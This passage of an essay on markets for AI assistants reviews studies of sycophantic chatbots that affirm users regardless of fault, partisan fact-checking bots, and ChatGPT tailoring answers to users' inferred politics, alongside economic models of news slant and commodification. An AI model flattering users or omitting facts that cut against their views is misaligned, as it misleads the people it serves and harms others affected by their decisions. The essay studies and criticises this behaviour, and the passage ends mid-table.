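Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in business settings in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*. They distinguish deciding what is right from upholding rules that someone else has set. In one experiment, 299 people read about a bank that had put either an AI or an executive in charge of making sure it followed its ethical rules. On seven-point scales, participants rated the bank with the AI 5.24 and the bank with the executive 4.21. They also suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), which seemed to explain part of the difference in the bank's ratings.

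Another experiment weakened the explanation that the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of motives. Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics. This made people less willing to buy from either company, but the AI kept roughly the same small lead, which should have disappeared if the explanation were right.

In the last experiment, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. On a scale where 100 meant a full preference for the AI, the average was 46.9 for applying existing labour standards and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. Both averages are below the midpoint, so people leaned towards the human for both jobs, though only slightly for applying existing standards. Of those asked about setting the standards, 52% gave reasons to do with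 the special nature of moral questions, such as their complexity or the emotions involved.

None of these people were asking for advice about their own lives, so the findings may not apply to personal advice. Someone who thinks an AI should not set a company's labour standards may still ask one whether to forgive her father. If the findings do apply, people will trust an assistant partly because it seems to want nothing from them. But the company that trains it wants them to renew their subscriptions, and they may not think to discount a program's compliments as they would a salesman's.

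### People with nobody else to ask

Sandel would ask whether selling reassurance degrades guidance as a practice. "You did nothing wrong" would comfort people less if they knew the speaker said it to keep them as customers, just as a wedding toast means less if people know it was bought. His account also covers the wider habit of taking problems to friends, who have to listen and sometimes take the other person's side.

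Some evidence suggests that flattering assistants could weaken this habit. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either an affirming or a neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally confide in. Those who had used the affirming assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the matter enough. The difference in expected effort was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person from the affirming group would expect more effort than one from the neutral group only about 55% of the time.

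In the three-week study, people using a neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points on average. For those using an affirming assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, which seems to explain some of their lower satisfaction with human company. They did not spend less time with others, but the study ended too soon to show whether they eventually would. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an affirming assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than one with a neutral assistant did. This adds to the suspicion that harsh criticism produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured.

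Sandel's objection has less force for people who have nobody to talk to. A widower who lives alone and asks an assistant whether he was a bad husband is not using it in place of a friend who would have answered better. He may need kindness more than an assessment. But if he really wants to know, a kind answer doesn't help him if the assistant would have given it whatever he had done.

Satz would ask what position the customer is in. Someone who seeks guidance usually can't tell whether it is good, and so has weak agency. Anthropic found that some users said they turned to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional, which makes them vulnerable in Satz's sense. And if an assistant persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, some of the harm falls on her, though she has never used the assistant.

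The experiments do not suggest that isolated people are more easily swayed, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects among participants with weaker social ties. Satz's concern about people with few alternatives still applies, because the same bad advice does more damage to someone who has no friend to correct it. These studies provide little evidence about severe distress. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting people.

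Satz (2023) separates markets that are troubling because of what they trade, such as votes, from those whose problems come only from their circumstances, such as buyers lacking information. If moral guidance is the second kind, telling users that an AI assistant flatters them should help a lot.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning people about an assistant's flattery protects them from it. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same flattering assistant. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first said the chatbot was an AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that this harms relationships and well-being. The first banner had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the assistant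 slightly less and made them less likely to want to use it again, but neither reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The warnings did little to protect people, perhaps because they felt just as understood as before, though the study cannot rule out a small benefit.

### When demand for a moral AI destroys itself

Some customers want an AI with firm moral limits. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how demand for such an AI could disappear. The AI in the model acts for its user instead of advising her, so the result applies only indirectly to moral guidance.

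People meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two strangers swapping goods by post, for example, can each send what they promised or send junk. Someone who cheats an honest partner gets *T* = 5, and the partner gets *S* = 0. If both are honest, each gets *R* = 3, and if both cheat, each gets *P* = 1. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction worth *b* = 3 when both sides are honest, but they cannot tell which type a stranger is.

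Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability *q*. If she cooperates, she expects *q*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − *q*)*S*, which is 6*q*. If she defects, she expects *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*, which is 4*q* + 1. Cooperating is at least as good once *q* reaches

κ = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*) = (1 − 0)/(3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2.

If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, nobody cooperates. Everyone gets a payoff of 1, including the many people who would have liked to be honest.

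Now suppose people can act through a "moral AI" that cannot defect, and that others can see who is using it. A conditional cooperator who meets one of its users knows the user will cooperate, so she cooperates too. This makes the moral AI worth using for some cooperators, as long as cooperators as a group make up more than (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*), or one sixth, of the population. But selfish people can also see who is using it, and they can cheat those users without risk of being cheated back.

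The formulas in the paper give the following results for populations with different shares of cooperators. The payoffs leave out the extra satisfaction *b*.

| Cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Cooperators' average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

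When 40% of people are cooperators, both groups do better with the AI than without it, when everyone gets a payoff of 1. But selfish people gain much more, and the model assumes that types with higher payoffs become more common over time. The share of cooperators therefore falls towards one sixth, and use of the moral AI falls to zero. Without the AI, both types would have kept getting equal payoffs, and the share of cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

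Ao and Wu also consider what happens when people can refuse to deal with a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. In one possible outcome, everyone adopts the moral AI and turns away anyone without it. Even selfish people adopt it, because otherwise nobody will trade with them. Everybody gets 3, and cooperators stop losing ground. In other possible outcomes, selfish people still do better, and the model does not predict which outcome a society would reach.

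These stages are theoretical, and nobody has observed a population going through them. The model also relies on the strong assumption that preferences spread with material success. People learn their values from parents, schools and religions too, and these need not favour whoever earns most. The moral AI in the model also binds its user, whereas a user can ignore advice.

The model does show that low demand for a moral product is poor evidence that the product is bad. In the first version, people stop using the moral AI because its users keep meeting partners who are free to cheat them. The same might happen with advice. If one person's assistant urged her to admit fault early and everyone else's told them to admit nothing, she could reasonably switch, even if she would prefer a world where every assistant urged people to admit fault early.

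### Choosing a strict adviser

The best defense of following demand is that people often want guidance that will not give in to them. They join religious orders, hire demanding coaches and ask blunt friends for an opinion. A devout Muslim may want an assistant that answers from Islamic teaching, and an atheist may want one that leaves religion out. A market can offer both. If a company or a government picked one morality for everybody, it would overrule at least one of them.

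That danger is real, and even the research on flattery shows some of it. Cheng and colleagues relied on Reddit voters to judge who was in the wrong, and they warn that their results probably reflect dominant American norms. Voters on such a forum might tell a man that he owes his parents none of his salary, even though he and his whole family think he owes them some. A uniform rule can also be wrong for particular people. An assistant that always encouraged reconciliation would help most quarrelling friends but could do terrible harm to a woman trying to leave a violent husband. Anthropic grades Claude's guidance against a document it wrote itself, and users who disagree with that document can do little except switch to another assistant.

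The reply is right about the choice of adviser. Someone who picks a rabbi because she accepts Jewish law is following her own convictions, but the rabbi can still tell her that she has broken that law. A market in advisers can let customers choose whom they ask without letting them choose the answer. This is the earlier distinction between paying for an adviser's time and paying for a verdict.

Sticking with a strict adviser is harder when the adviser is software. A woman who leaves her congregation over one unwelcome answer loses friends and probably has to explain herself. The user of an assistant can change a setting in the middle of a conversation and try one tradition after another until one excuses her. A company that loses customers whenever its strict adviser gives strict answers also has a reason to make it more lenient while keeping its name. Everyone in the warning-label experiment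 received the same flattering advice, so the results don't count against strict advisers, which would give different advice. They do suggest that a disclosure in the small print would not be enough to protect a customer whose adviser had become more lenient.

Sellers could state the standard an AI adviser follows, let outsiders test whether it still follows that standard when users object, and make a change of adviser take effect the next day instead of at once. These measures don't require agreement on a single morality. The customer's choice of moral tradition also doesn't bind the people she quarrels with. If she asks about a quarrel with her sister, for example, an adviser following any tradition can point out that it has heard only her account and ask how her sister would describe what happened.

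## Should political information go to those who will pay for it?

Someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel usually suffers some of the harm, but a voter who relies on bad information about an election suffers almost none, because one vote hardly ever changes the result and the harm is spread across everyone the winner governs. People could therefore get all the political information they were willing to pay for and still have far too little to govern themselves well.

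### What an informed vote is worth

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, they estimated the probability that a candidate would need that state to win, then multiplied it by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average chance was 1 in 60 million. Even in the four states where a vote was most likely to be decisive, including New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

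Suppose that the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off, and that an hour with an AI assistant would lead a woman who was going to stay at home to vote for that candidate. At odds of 1 in 60 million, her own expected gain is less than a thousandth of a cent. The expected gain to the whole population is

300,000,000 × $100 ÷ 60,000,000 = $500.

If the hour costs her $1 and she considers only her own gain, she won't buy it. Nearly all of the benefit is what economists call an externality, because it goes to people outside the purchase.

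The problem persists in larger electorates. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), argues that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The number of people who benefit grows with the electorate, so a good vote is worth roughly as much to the public in a large country as in a small one, even though its value to the voter shrinks towards nothing.

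The example is a favorable case for information, because it assumes that one candidate is better for everybody. When candidates would help different groups, an informed vote for one may leave the other's supporters worse off. The argument is most convincing for things that nearly all voters want, such as honest and competent officials.

James Hamilton, interviewed in Nieman Lab's *Lab Book Club* (2009), contrasts political information with information for consumers. Someone who reads up on cars gets a better car, but reading up on global warming doesn't get them a better climate policy. A man who believed that his car ran on water would soon find out he was wrong, but he could be wrong about the causes of a war for years without suffering for it. Likewise, users quickly discover that a program an AI assistant wrote doesn't run, but they may never discover that its account of a trade bill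 was wrong, so their ratings and renewals do less to keep it accurate about politics.

Anthony Downs made the classic version of this argument in 1957 and concluded that rational voters would remain ignorant. Bruns (2013), in *Elections and Market Provision of Information*, thinks this conclusion is too strong. In Bruns's model, all voters want the more competent candidate, newspapers use subscription money to investigate, and people who don't subscribe abstain. Subscribers therefore decide the election, and each subscription improves the information they use. Voters buy a fair amount of news, but each would rather let others pay, so its quality is too low, and the shortfall grows with the size of the electorate. In real elections, many uninformed people vote, which probably makes the shortfall more harmful.

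People also learn about politics by accident. Dyck and colleagues, in *Media versus Special Interests*, argue that profit-seeking media reduce political ignorance by mixing news with entertainment. They document how the "muckraking" magazines of the early twentieth century, which exposed corruption, affected the votes of members of Congress. An AI assistant mostly answers what people ask, so a user who never asks about politics may not come across any political information.

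### News that readers agree with

People who do want news may want it to agree with them. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers whose readers dislike slant but also dislike reports that contradict their beliefs. A newspaper can slant a story without printing anything false, by choosing which details to include. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and print a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another can report that unemployment has "inched up" by 0.2 percentage points and quote a cheerful stock market strategist.

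A reader with belief *b* who buys a paper at price *P* gets the utility

*U* = *ū* − *χs*² − *φ*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*.

The newspaper receives data *d*, adds a slant *s* and reports the news *n* = *d* + *s*. The constant *ū* is what reading the news is worth to the reader before subtracting her losses from slant and from being contradicted. The parameter *χ* measures how much she dislikes slant, and *φ* how much she dislikes being contradicted. If *φ* is zero, she wants only information, and newspapers report the data without slant, whether or not they have rivals.

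Let *χ* and *φ* both equal 1, and let readers' beliefs about the economy be spread evenly from −1 (terrible) to 1 (excellent). A paper that slants towards a position *B* then reports the midpoint between *B* and the data. A single paper trying to keep all its readers chooses *B* = 0. Two competing papers choose −1.5 and 1.5, if readers value news enough to keep buying it. Suppose the data are mildly good, at 0.4. The last column of the table gives the most optimistic reader's total loss from slant and contradiction, excluding the paper's price.

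| Report | News (*n*) | Slant (*s*) | Most optimistic reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data without slant | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Single paper | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.68 |
| Pessimists' paper | −0.55 | −0.95 | 3.31 |
| Optimists' paper | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Competition has given the optimist a newspaper she likes slightly better than the plain facts, while the pessimists read that the economy is in trouble, although the data are mildly good.

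Even the optimist would prefer a report of 0.70, so her paper slants more than she wants. The papers take positions beyond those of their most extreme readers because being further apart lets them charge more. In this example the price equals the distance between their positions, so papers at −1 and 1 would charge 2, while papers at −1.5 and 1.5 charge 3. A paper that moved even further out would lose too many readers in the middle. This part of the result depends on price competition, so it may not apply to free AI assistants, though they would still have a reason to agree with the user.

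When all readers share a belief, competing newspapers both slant towards it, and competition only lowers the price. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest coverage of an unpopular foreign country as an example. When readers disagree, each newspaper prints what the other leaves out, so someone who reads both can recover all the facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety in readers' beliefs does more for accuracy than competition, although it helps only those who read both newspapers.

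*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) explains how news can be slanted even if nobody prefers slanted news. In its model, customers want accurate news but judge an outlet's quality partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe, so outlets slant their reports toward those beliefs to seem reliable. Competition between independently owned outlets can reduce this slant, as can independent evidence of what is true. Whether competition helps therefore depends on whether people want to hear that they are right or just mistake agreement for accuracy.

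Better-informed voters can make worse choices. Yuksel (2019) presents a model in which competing news firms specialise in the issues that divide the electorate. Each voter learns more about those issues but pays less attention to qualities that everyone values in a candidate. As a result, the candidate who would be best for society loses votes.

### Readers, owners and accuracy

*What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) tested whether readers or owners determine a newspaper's slant by comparing the language of 433 American newspapers with speeches in Congress. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that used "death tax" more often scored as more Republican. The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant,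 while its owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. The average newspaper's slant was also close to the one that would have earned it the most money.

Owners can still influence political coverage. After the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought several local television stations in 2017, the stations' political coverage moved to the right without attracting more viewers, which is hard to explain by demand. The owner of an AI model may have more influence than the owner of one newspaper, because a single decision about training or instructions can affect every user.

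In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested what readers want in experiments with more than 7,000 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. A congressional office had estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the lost jobs. Participants learned about one of these articles and could then sign up for a newsletter of the *Herald*'s economic coverage. A parallel experiment used articles about a Republican healthcare plan, one of which left out the figure that favoured the Republicans.

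| Voters | Change in sign-ups after right-wing bias | Change in sign-ups after left-wing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | +0.5 points (not significant) | −5.2 points |
| Biden voters | −8.6 points | −2.6 points (not significant) |

Among the voters whose demand fell significantly, only 18% to 19% had signed up when the reporting was balanced, so these falls are large. Readers were less likely to sign up when the reporting was biased against their own side, but bias towards their side changed demand little. Chopra and colleagues estimate that readers care about equally about accuracy and about having their views confirmed. That is more concern for accuracy than cynics might expect, given how little most people gain personally from accurate political news. But a company that followed this demand would still have much more reason to correct bias against its readers' side than bias towards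 it.

### Choosing a chatbot from one's own side

Giving an AI assistant a political slant is cheap. Hamilton attributes the rise of independent newspapers after about 1870 partly to expensive high-speed presses, whose owners needed readers from both parties to cover the cost. He thinks cheap online publishing has since brought partisan outlets back. Training a leading AI model is very expensive, which gives a company a similar reason to please everyone. But once the model exists, the company can slant it with a few lines of instructions.

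He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.1. They gave one a left-leaning persona and the other a right-leaning one, and limited each chatbot's searches to news outlets that matched its persona. In one study, 412 Americans used both chatbots. In another, 293 chose one after seeing which outlets each relied on, such as *The Guardian* for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News for the right-leaning one. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one, so the choice may have reflected the outlets' reputations as well as party loyalty.

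Both chatbots were usually right, though the right-leaning one made somewhat more mistakes. The ranges cover the two studies.

| Headlines | Left-leaning chatbot correct | Right-leaning chatbot correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 88–91% | 80–86% |
| False | 90–91% | 85–91% |

Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after consulting a chatbot. When the chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points in one study and 1.09 in the other. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much, 0.96 and 1.02 points. People were less easily misled about false headlines. Trust in these rose by 0.45 and 0.27 points when the chatbot wrongly called them true, and fell by 0.78 and 0.85 when it correctly called them false.

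A chatbot's politics made little difference to whether people believed it. The main exception was that true headlines that conflicted with participants' politics gained less trust when the chatbot's politics also seemed far from their own. So people who choose an assistant that shares their politics may still listen to facts they dislike, as long as the assistant reports them.

A commercial product might not report them. He and colleagues told both chatbots to cite independent fact-checkers where possible, which probably kept the chatbots accurate, but a company selling a partisan assistant could leave that instruction out. True-or-false verdicts also don't capture most of the slant that Mullainathan and Shleifer describe. An assistant could judge every headline correctly and still mention only job losses when someone asks about the minimum wage.

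The clearest example of an assistant marketed on its politics is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI configured to be "not woke". Early research cited by He and colleagues found that Republicans on X, Musk's social network, tended to choose Grok for fact-checks over Perplexity, a more neutral rival. Musk has also blamed left-wing bias in AI on "woke" training data, so Grok may reflect his views as well as demand.

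The market for leading AI assistants doesn't look divided between left and right. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 24,717 writing tasks each, covering 107 policy proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. ChatGPT was more often neutral or ambivalent, and Grok differed most on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. If most assistants lean the same way on an issue, users won't discover what they leave out by switching from one to another.

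### Answers that follow the user's politics

A company doesn't need separate products for the left and the right if one assistant can adapt to each user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, tested whether ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, did this without being told the user's party. They gave it either Republican-leaning or Democratic-leaning views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through its custom instructions, which users write themselves, or through its memory of earlier chats. They then opened new conversations and asked eight questions on other subjects.

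ChatGPT's answers tended to fit the politics it could infer. They mentioned "economy" and "local" more for the Republican-leaning user, and "democracy" and "global" more for the Democratic-leaning user. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The study was small, relied heavily on the researchers' reading of the answers, and tested a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A change of emphasis may also be harmless. A farmer who asks about climate policy might reasonably want to hear about farming first. The change becomes a problem if the answer omits something that counts against what she already thinks.

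Mullainathan and Shleifer's model suggests what could happen if companies took this further, though the model is about newspapers. An assistant that gave each user the report she liked best would report 0.70 to the most optimistic user and −0.30 to the most pessimistic. Both reports are closer to the data than those of the competing newspapers. But someone who read both newspapers could recover omitted facts because the two slanted in opposite directions. Two assistants that both know a user's politics may leave out the same facts, in which case consulting the second will not reveal them.

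She may not notice, either. Anyone can see what a newspaper tells its other readers, but an assistant's user normally sees only the answers it gives her. She could ask for the strongest case against her view, which is much easier than subscribing to a second newspaper, but people who assume their assistant is impartial have little reason to ask.

### The cost of seeming biased

An assistant that treats everyone alike can still lose people's trust if they think it favours their opponents. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example about rent control or trade deficits. ChatGPT, told to remain truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Some participants had first read that its training data favoured sources from the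 opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller change (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. After the warning, participants wrote and argued more rather than simply ignoring ChatGPT, and Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way.

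This seems to conflict with the fact-checking study, where a chatbot's politics hardly mattered. But disputing whether something happened is harder than disputing the effects of rent control. An explicit accusation of bias may also make people warier than a list of news outlets would.

A rival or a politician can make a fair assistant less persuasive by warning people that it is unfair. The company can protect itself by making the assistant's fairness easier to check, but it may find it cheaper to reassure users that the assistant is on their side. Some suspicion is healthy, though, because people are right to give a biased assistant's arguments less weight.

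### When the government is the buyer

Governments also buy AI assistants, and some want to specify the assistants' politics. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" that should not influence answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from December 2025 that the US government would require companies to measure political bias in the AI they sell to it.

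A rule of this kind makes sense because civil servants work for people of every party. If they use an assistant to summarise letters from the public, it should do so equally fairly whatever the writer's party. The government also differs from a private customer because voters can replace the people who decide what it buys.

Yet the buyer has a stake in the disputes, because assistants will describe the policies of the same administration that defines neutrality. The order's title refers to a complaint from the right, while prominent Democrats worry more that AI repeats prejudices from its training data. Some research finds racial and gender bias in AI summaries of political news. A later administration could keep the neutrality requirement and replace the examples.

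The effects could also reach people who never deal with a federal agency, because a company that sells everyone the same model might change it to keep a government contract. The company could avoid this by giving the model separate instructions for agencies. Measuring bias would be safest if companies had to publish the tests as well as the scores, so that people who disagreed with the government's idea of neutrality could show where it went wrong.

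### Voice, duty and equal standing

Anderson's contrast between exit and voice fits politically matched assistants well. A man who dislikes what one assistant tells him about immigration can switch to another, and nobody else learns that he disagreed or why. If he had read the same thing in the local paper, he could have written to the editor, and his neighbours could have answered him. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did argue back, which may have done them some good, but they argued only with ChatGPT, so their fellow citizens didn't hear their objections.

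Hamilton says some people watch C-SPAN, the channel that broadcasts Congress, the way others watch sport. There is nothing wrong with that, but someone deciding how to vote needs the facts that make their side look bad. A company that responds only to what people want may treat that voter as a fan and leave those facts out.

Sandel's objection concerns the civic norm that citizens should know what they are voting on. This norm matters because self-interest gives people little reason to inform themselves. Hamilton thinks some people follow the news because they regard it, like voting, as part of being a citizen, and don't calculate their odds of deciding an election. If companies present political answers as another comfort to choose by taste, people might come to see being informed the same way.

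No experiment has shown that this happens, and charging for news does not seem to have such an effect by itself, since a person can subscribe to a newspaper out of duty. The worry is more plausible when a product promises to agree with its users, because it then appeals to a motive that competes with duty. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, participants who had seen biased reporting were less likely to mention accuracy when they explained their decision about the newsletter. They may have been avoiding an uncomfortable subject, which would suggest that they still felt they ought to care about accuracy.

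Satz's objection is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how people ought to feel about news. Someone whose assistant leaves out the opposing case has weak agency, since she can't know what is missing. The omission also harms others because, as with the sale of votes, the result binds people who took no part in the transaction, including those who informed themselves carefully.

Citizens' equal standing also matters. If subscribers get well-researched answers about a ballot measure and free users get thin ones, poorer citizens will have as many votes as richer ones but be less able to use them in their own interests. For example, a change to housing benefit may matter most to voters who would struggle to pay for a good explanation of it.

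This objection does not apply to all political information. A lobbyist who pays for an hourly briefing on a committee's amendments is buying a tool for her job. Other citizens don't need the same briefing to be her equals, but they do need to be able to find out how the law will affect them.

### Newspapers, rival assistants and neutrality

It would be odd to object to an AI company charging for its service when people have long bought newspapers, many of them openly partisan, and democracy has survived. Political parties even subsidised much of the American press before 1870. The comparison also defends an assistant that openly takes a conservative or socialist view. It works less well for one that claims to be impartial but adjusts its answers to each user, because opponents can read a partisan newspaper and answer it in public, which is harder when only one user sees each answer.

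A stronger reply is that competing assistants protect people from a single official line. In 1945 the US Supreme Court defended a diverse press, reasoning that right conclusions are more likely to come from "a multitude of tongues" than from authoritative selection. The fact-checking study adds support to this argument, because people trusted true headlines less when a chatbot wrongly called them false. If everyone relied on one assistant, a single mistake or government instruction could mislead the whole country.

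That is a convincing case for having several assistants, but a weaker one for letting demand decide what each reports. Rivals correct one another only if they leave out different things and people consult more than one. Demand may make assistants differ, but people may still not want to compare them. Companies could also compete on clarity, speed and depth while each included the main facts on both sides, as only one of the two *Boston Herald* articles did by giving both figures.

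Neutrality is also hard to define. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that it has several meanings, some incompatible, and that removing all political judgement is neither possible nor clearly desirable. Even the name an assistant uses for the tax on inheritances can imply a political view. People are also poor judges of neutrality. Hamilton found that people are more likely to call an outlet biased the further their politics are from those of its average reader or viewer. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test, ChatGPT's answers to a user with no stated views most resembled its answers to the Democratic-leaning user with custom instructions. A Republican might call that proof of bias, while a Democrat might think the answers were just sensible.

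Nobody should expect a perfectly neutral assistant, and any authority that claims to have defined one deserves suspicion. But people can detect some failures without agreeing on a definition. For example, two users with opposite politics could ask the same question about the minimum wage and compare the answers. The order, tone and examples might differ for good reasons. But if only one answer mentions the lost jobs, or only one mentions the people lifted out of poverty, the assistant has failed the user who wasn't told, even if both users liked their answers.

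## If not willingness to pay, what should allocate these goods?

An assistant that leaves out half the facts serves a voter badly, but that alone doesn't justify a ban on selling it, because she might turn to a source that misleads her more. Semrau (2017), in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, argues that philosophers on both sides of the argument about markets fail to compare a market with what people would do without it, and that they cannot say which markets a society should allow until they do.

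### Compared with what?

Semrau distinguishes two ways of assessing a market. A constitutive assessment judges the market's own transactions by some standard, such as freedom, equality or welfare. A comparative assessment uses the same standard to work out what difference the market makes. If *E* measures how well things go by that standard, the comparative value of a market *T* depends on

*E*(all markets, including *T*) − *E*(the best available alternative without *T*).

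Semrau likens a constitutive assessment to a person's weight. A heavy man may need to diet, or he may just be very tall, in which case eating less could harm him.

Semrau holds that only the comparative assessment can justify closing a market, regulating it or leaving it open. The argument rests on a modest requirement, called "Not-worse", that a theory must not recommend actions expected to make things worse by the theory's own standard.

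Kidney sales show how the two assessments can differ. Semrau grants, for the sake of argument, that the harm to people who sell a kidney outweighs the payment. A ban could still hurt would-be sellers if they turned to dangerous work or crime instead. The two assessments are likely to differ most for the most desperate people, because even their best option is bad.

Semrau applies the test to Anderson's view of prostitution. Anderson objects to prostitution but accepts that a ban must not drive women to starvation, so she would delay the ban until they had better opportunities. Semrau replies that a ban would be unnecessary once nobody needed the work, and that an earlier ban would hurt the women who did. Satz concedes that banning a noxious market might be worse by her own values than allowing it, which leaves open what to do about such a market.

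Semrau argues that Brennan and Jaworski, like Anderson and Satz, wrongly judge a market only by its own transactions. Brennan and Jaworski infer that a market is acceptable because its transactions are. Semrau imagines a world in which everyone's well-being is 10 until a market in apples appears, then falls to 2. Each sale is innocent by ordinary moral standards, but people should still close the market.

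### How the philosophers could reply

Anderson has the easiest reply, because her criterion already requires a comparison. Semrau quotes her view that the state has a case for restricting a sale "if doing so increases freedom", and nobody could judge that without considering what would replace the sale. Critics can only complain that she doesn't complete the comparison. The dilemma about prostitution also assumes that only women without other options sell sex. If some women with good options also sell sex, and the trade lowers the standing of women in general, as Satz thinks, a ban could still do some good after poverty had ended.

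Satz can say that her parameters are for diagnosis, and that she never claimed society should ban every noxious market. Semrau goes too far in denying that constitutive assessments can guide even regulation, on the grounds that improving one market may make matters worse elsewhere. Suppose a legislator learns that a market harms buyers because they can't judge quality, and that poverty has little to do with it. She still has to compare remedies, but she has a good idea which ones to compare.

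Brennan and Jaworski could answer that the apple story does not contradict their thesis. They claim that no good is inherently unfit for sale, which is compatible with closing a particular market in a good. But a thesis that modest gives a legislature little help in deciding which markets to close.

The comparison also matters less when we judge a seller's own conduct. A salesman who lies to a customer can't excuse himself by saying a competitor would have told her a worse lie. So a company can wrong its users by misleading them, even if a law against its product would do more harm than good.

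The case for a legal ban depends a lot on which alternatives count as available. Suppose a free assistant steers people towards sponsors' loans and leaves each user $5 a month worse off than having no adviser. If a ban sent them to loan websites that left them $12 a month worse off, each would lose another $7. If it led the company to offer an honest free assistant that left them $3 a month better off, each would gain $8. The company has the best information about which would happen, but it also has a financial reason to predict the first.

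### Selling a service without selling all its terms

Most of the alternatives to demand-driven values leave some kind of market in place. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, and that injustice arises when money can buy all the others. He called a transaction that a society does not allow money to settle a "blocked exchange". Votes and court verdicts are standard examples. Exemption from military service is another, although during the American Civil War a drafted man could buy his way out for $300.

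A society can ban one kind of exchange without banning related ones. For example, it could let companies sell AI assistants and advertising but forbid advertisers from buying unlabelled recommendations.

The result is what the legal scholar Margaret Radin calls incomplete commodification, in which people can sell a thing but some of its terms are not for sale. An employer can buy labour, but not for less than the minimum wage, even from someone willing to accept less. In many American states, a landlord can charge market rent but can't offer a discount to a tenant who gives up the right to a habitable home.

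Rules like these may hurt the people they are meant to protect. A poor tenant might prefer a cheap, cold flat to none at all. Radin called a related problem the double bind, in which permitting a degrading sale may deepen the seller's oppression, but forbidding it may leave her in circumstances she considers worse. The risk is serious for housing because heating costs money, and landlords who must provide it may let fewer flats. It is less serious for sincerity, which costs a company little to provide, although a company that forgoes what it could have earned by misleading people might cut back its free plan.

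At least five arrangements could limit the influence of willingness to pay on AI assistants. They can be combined.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed minimum of honesty | The developer, or a legislature | The developer, in lost revenue | Honesty |
| Limits on advertising | A legislature, or the developer | Users, through higher prices or less free use, and the developer | Moral guidance |
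| Professional or fiduciary duties | Courts, regulators or a professional body | Developers, and customers through prices | Moral guidance |
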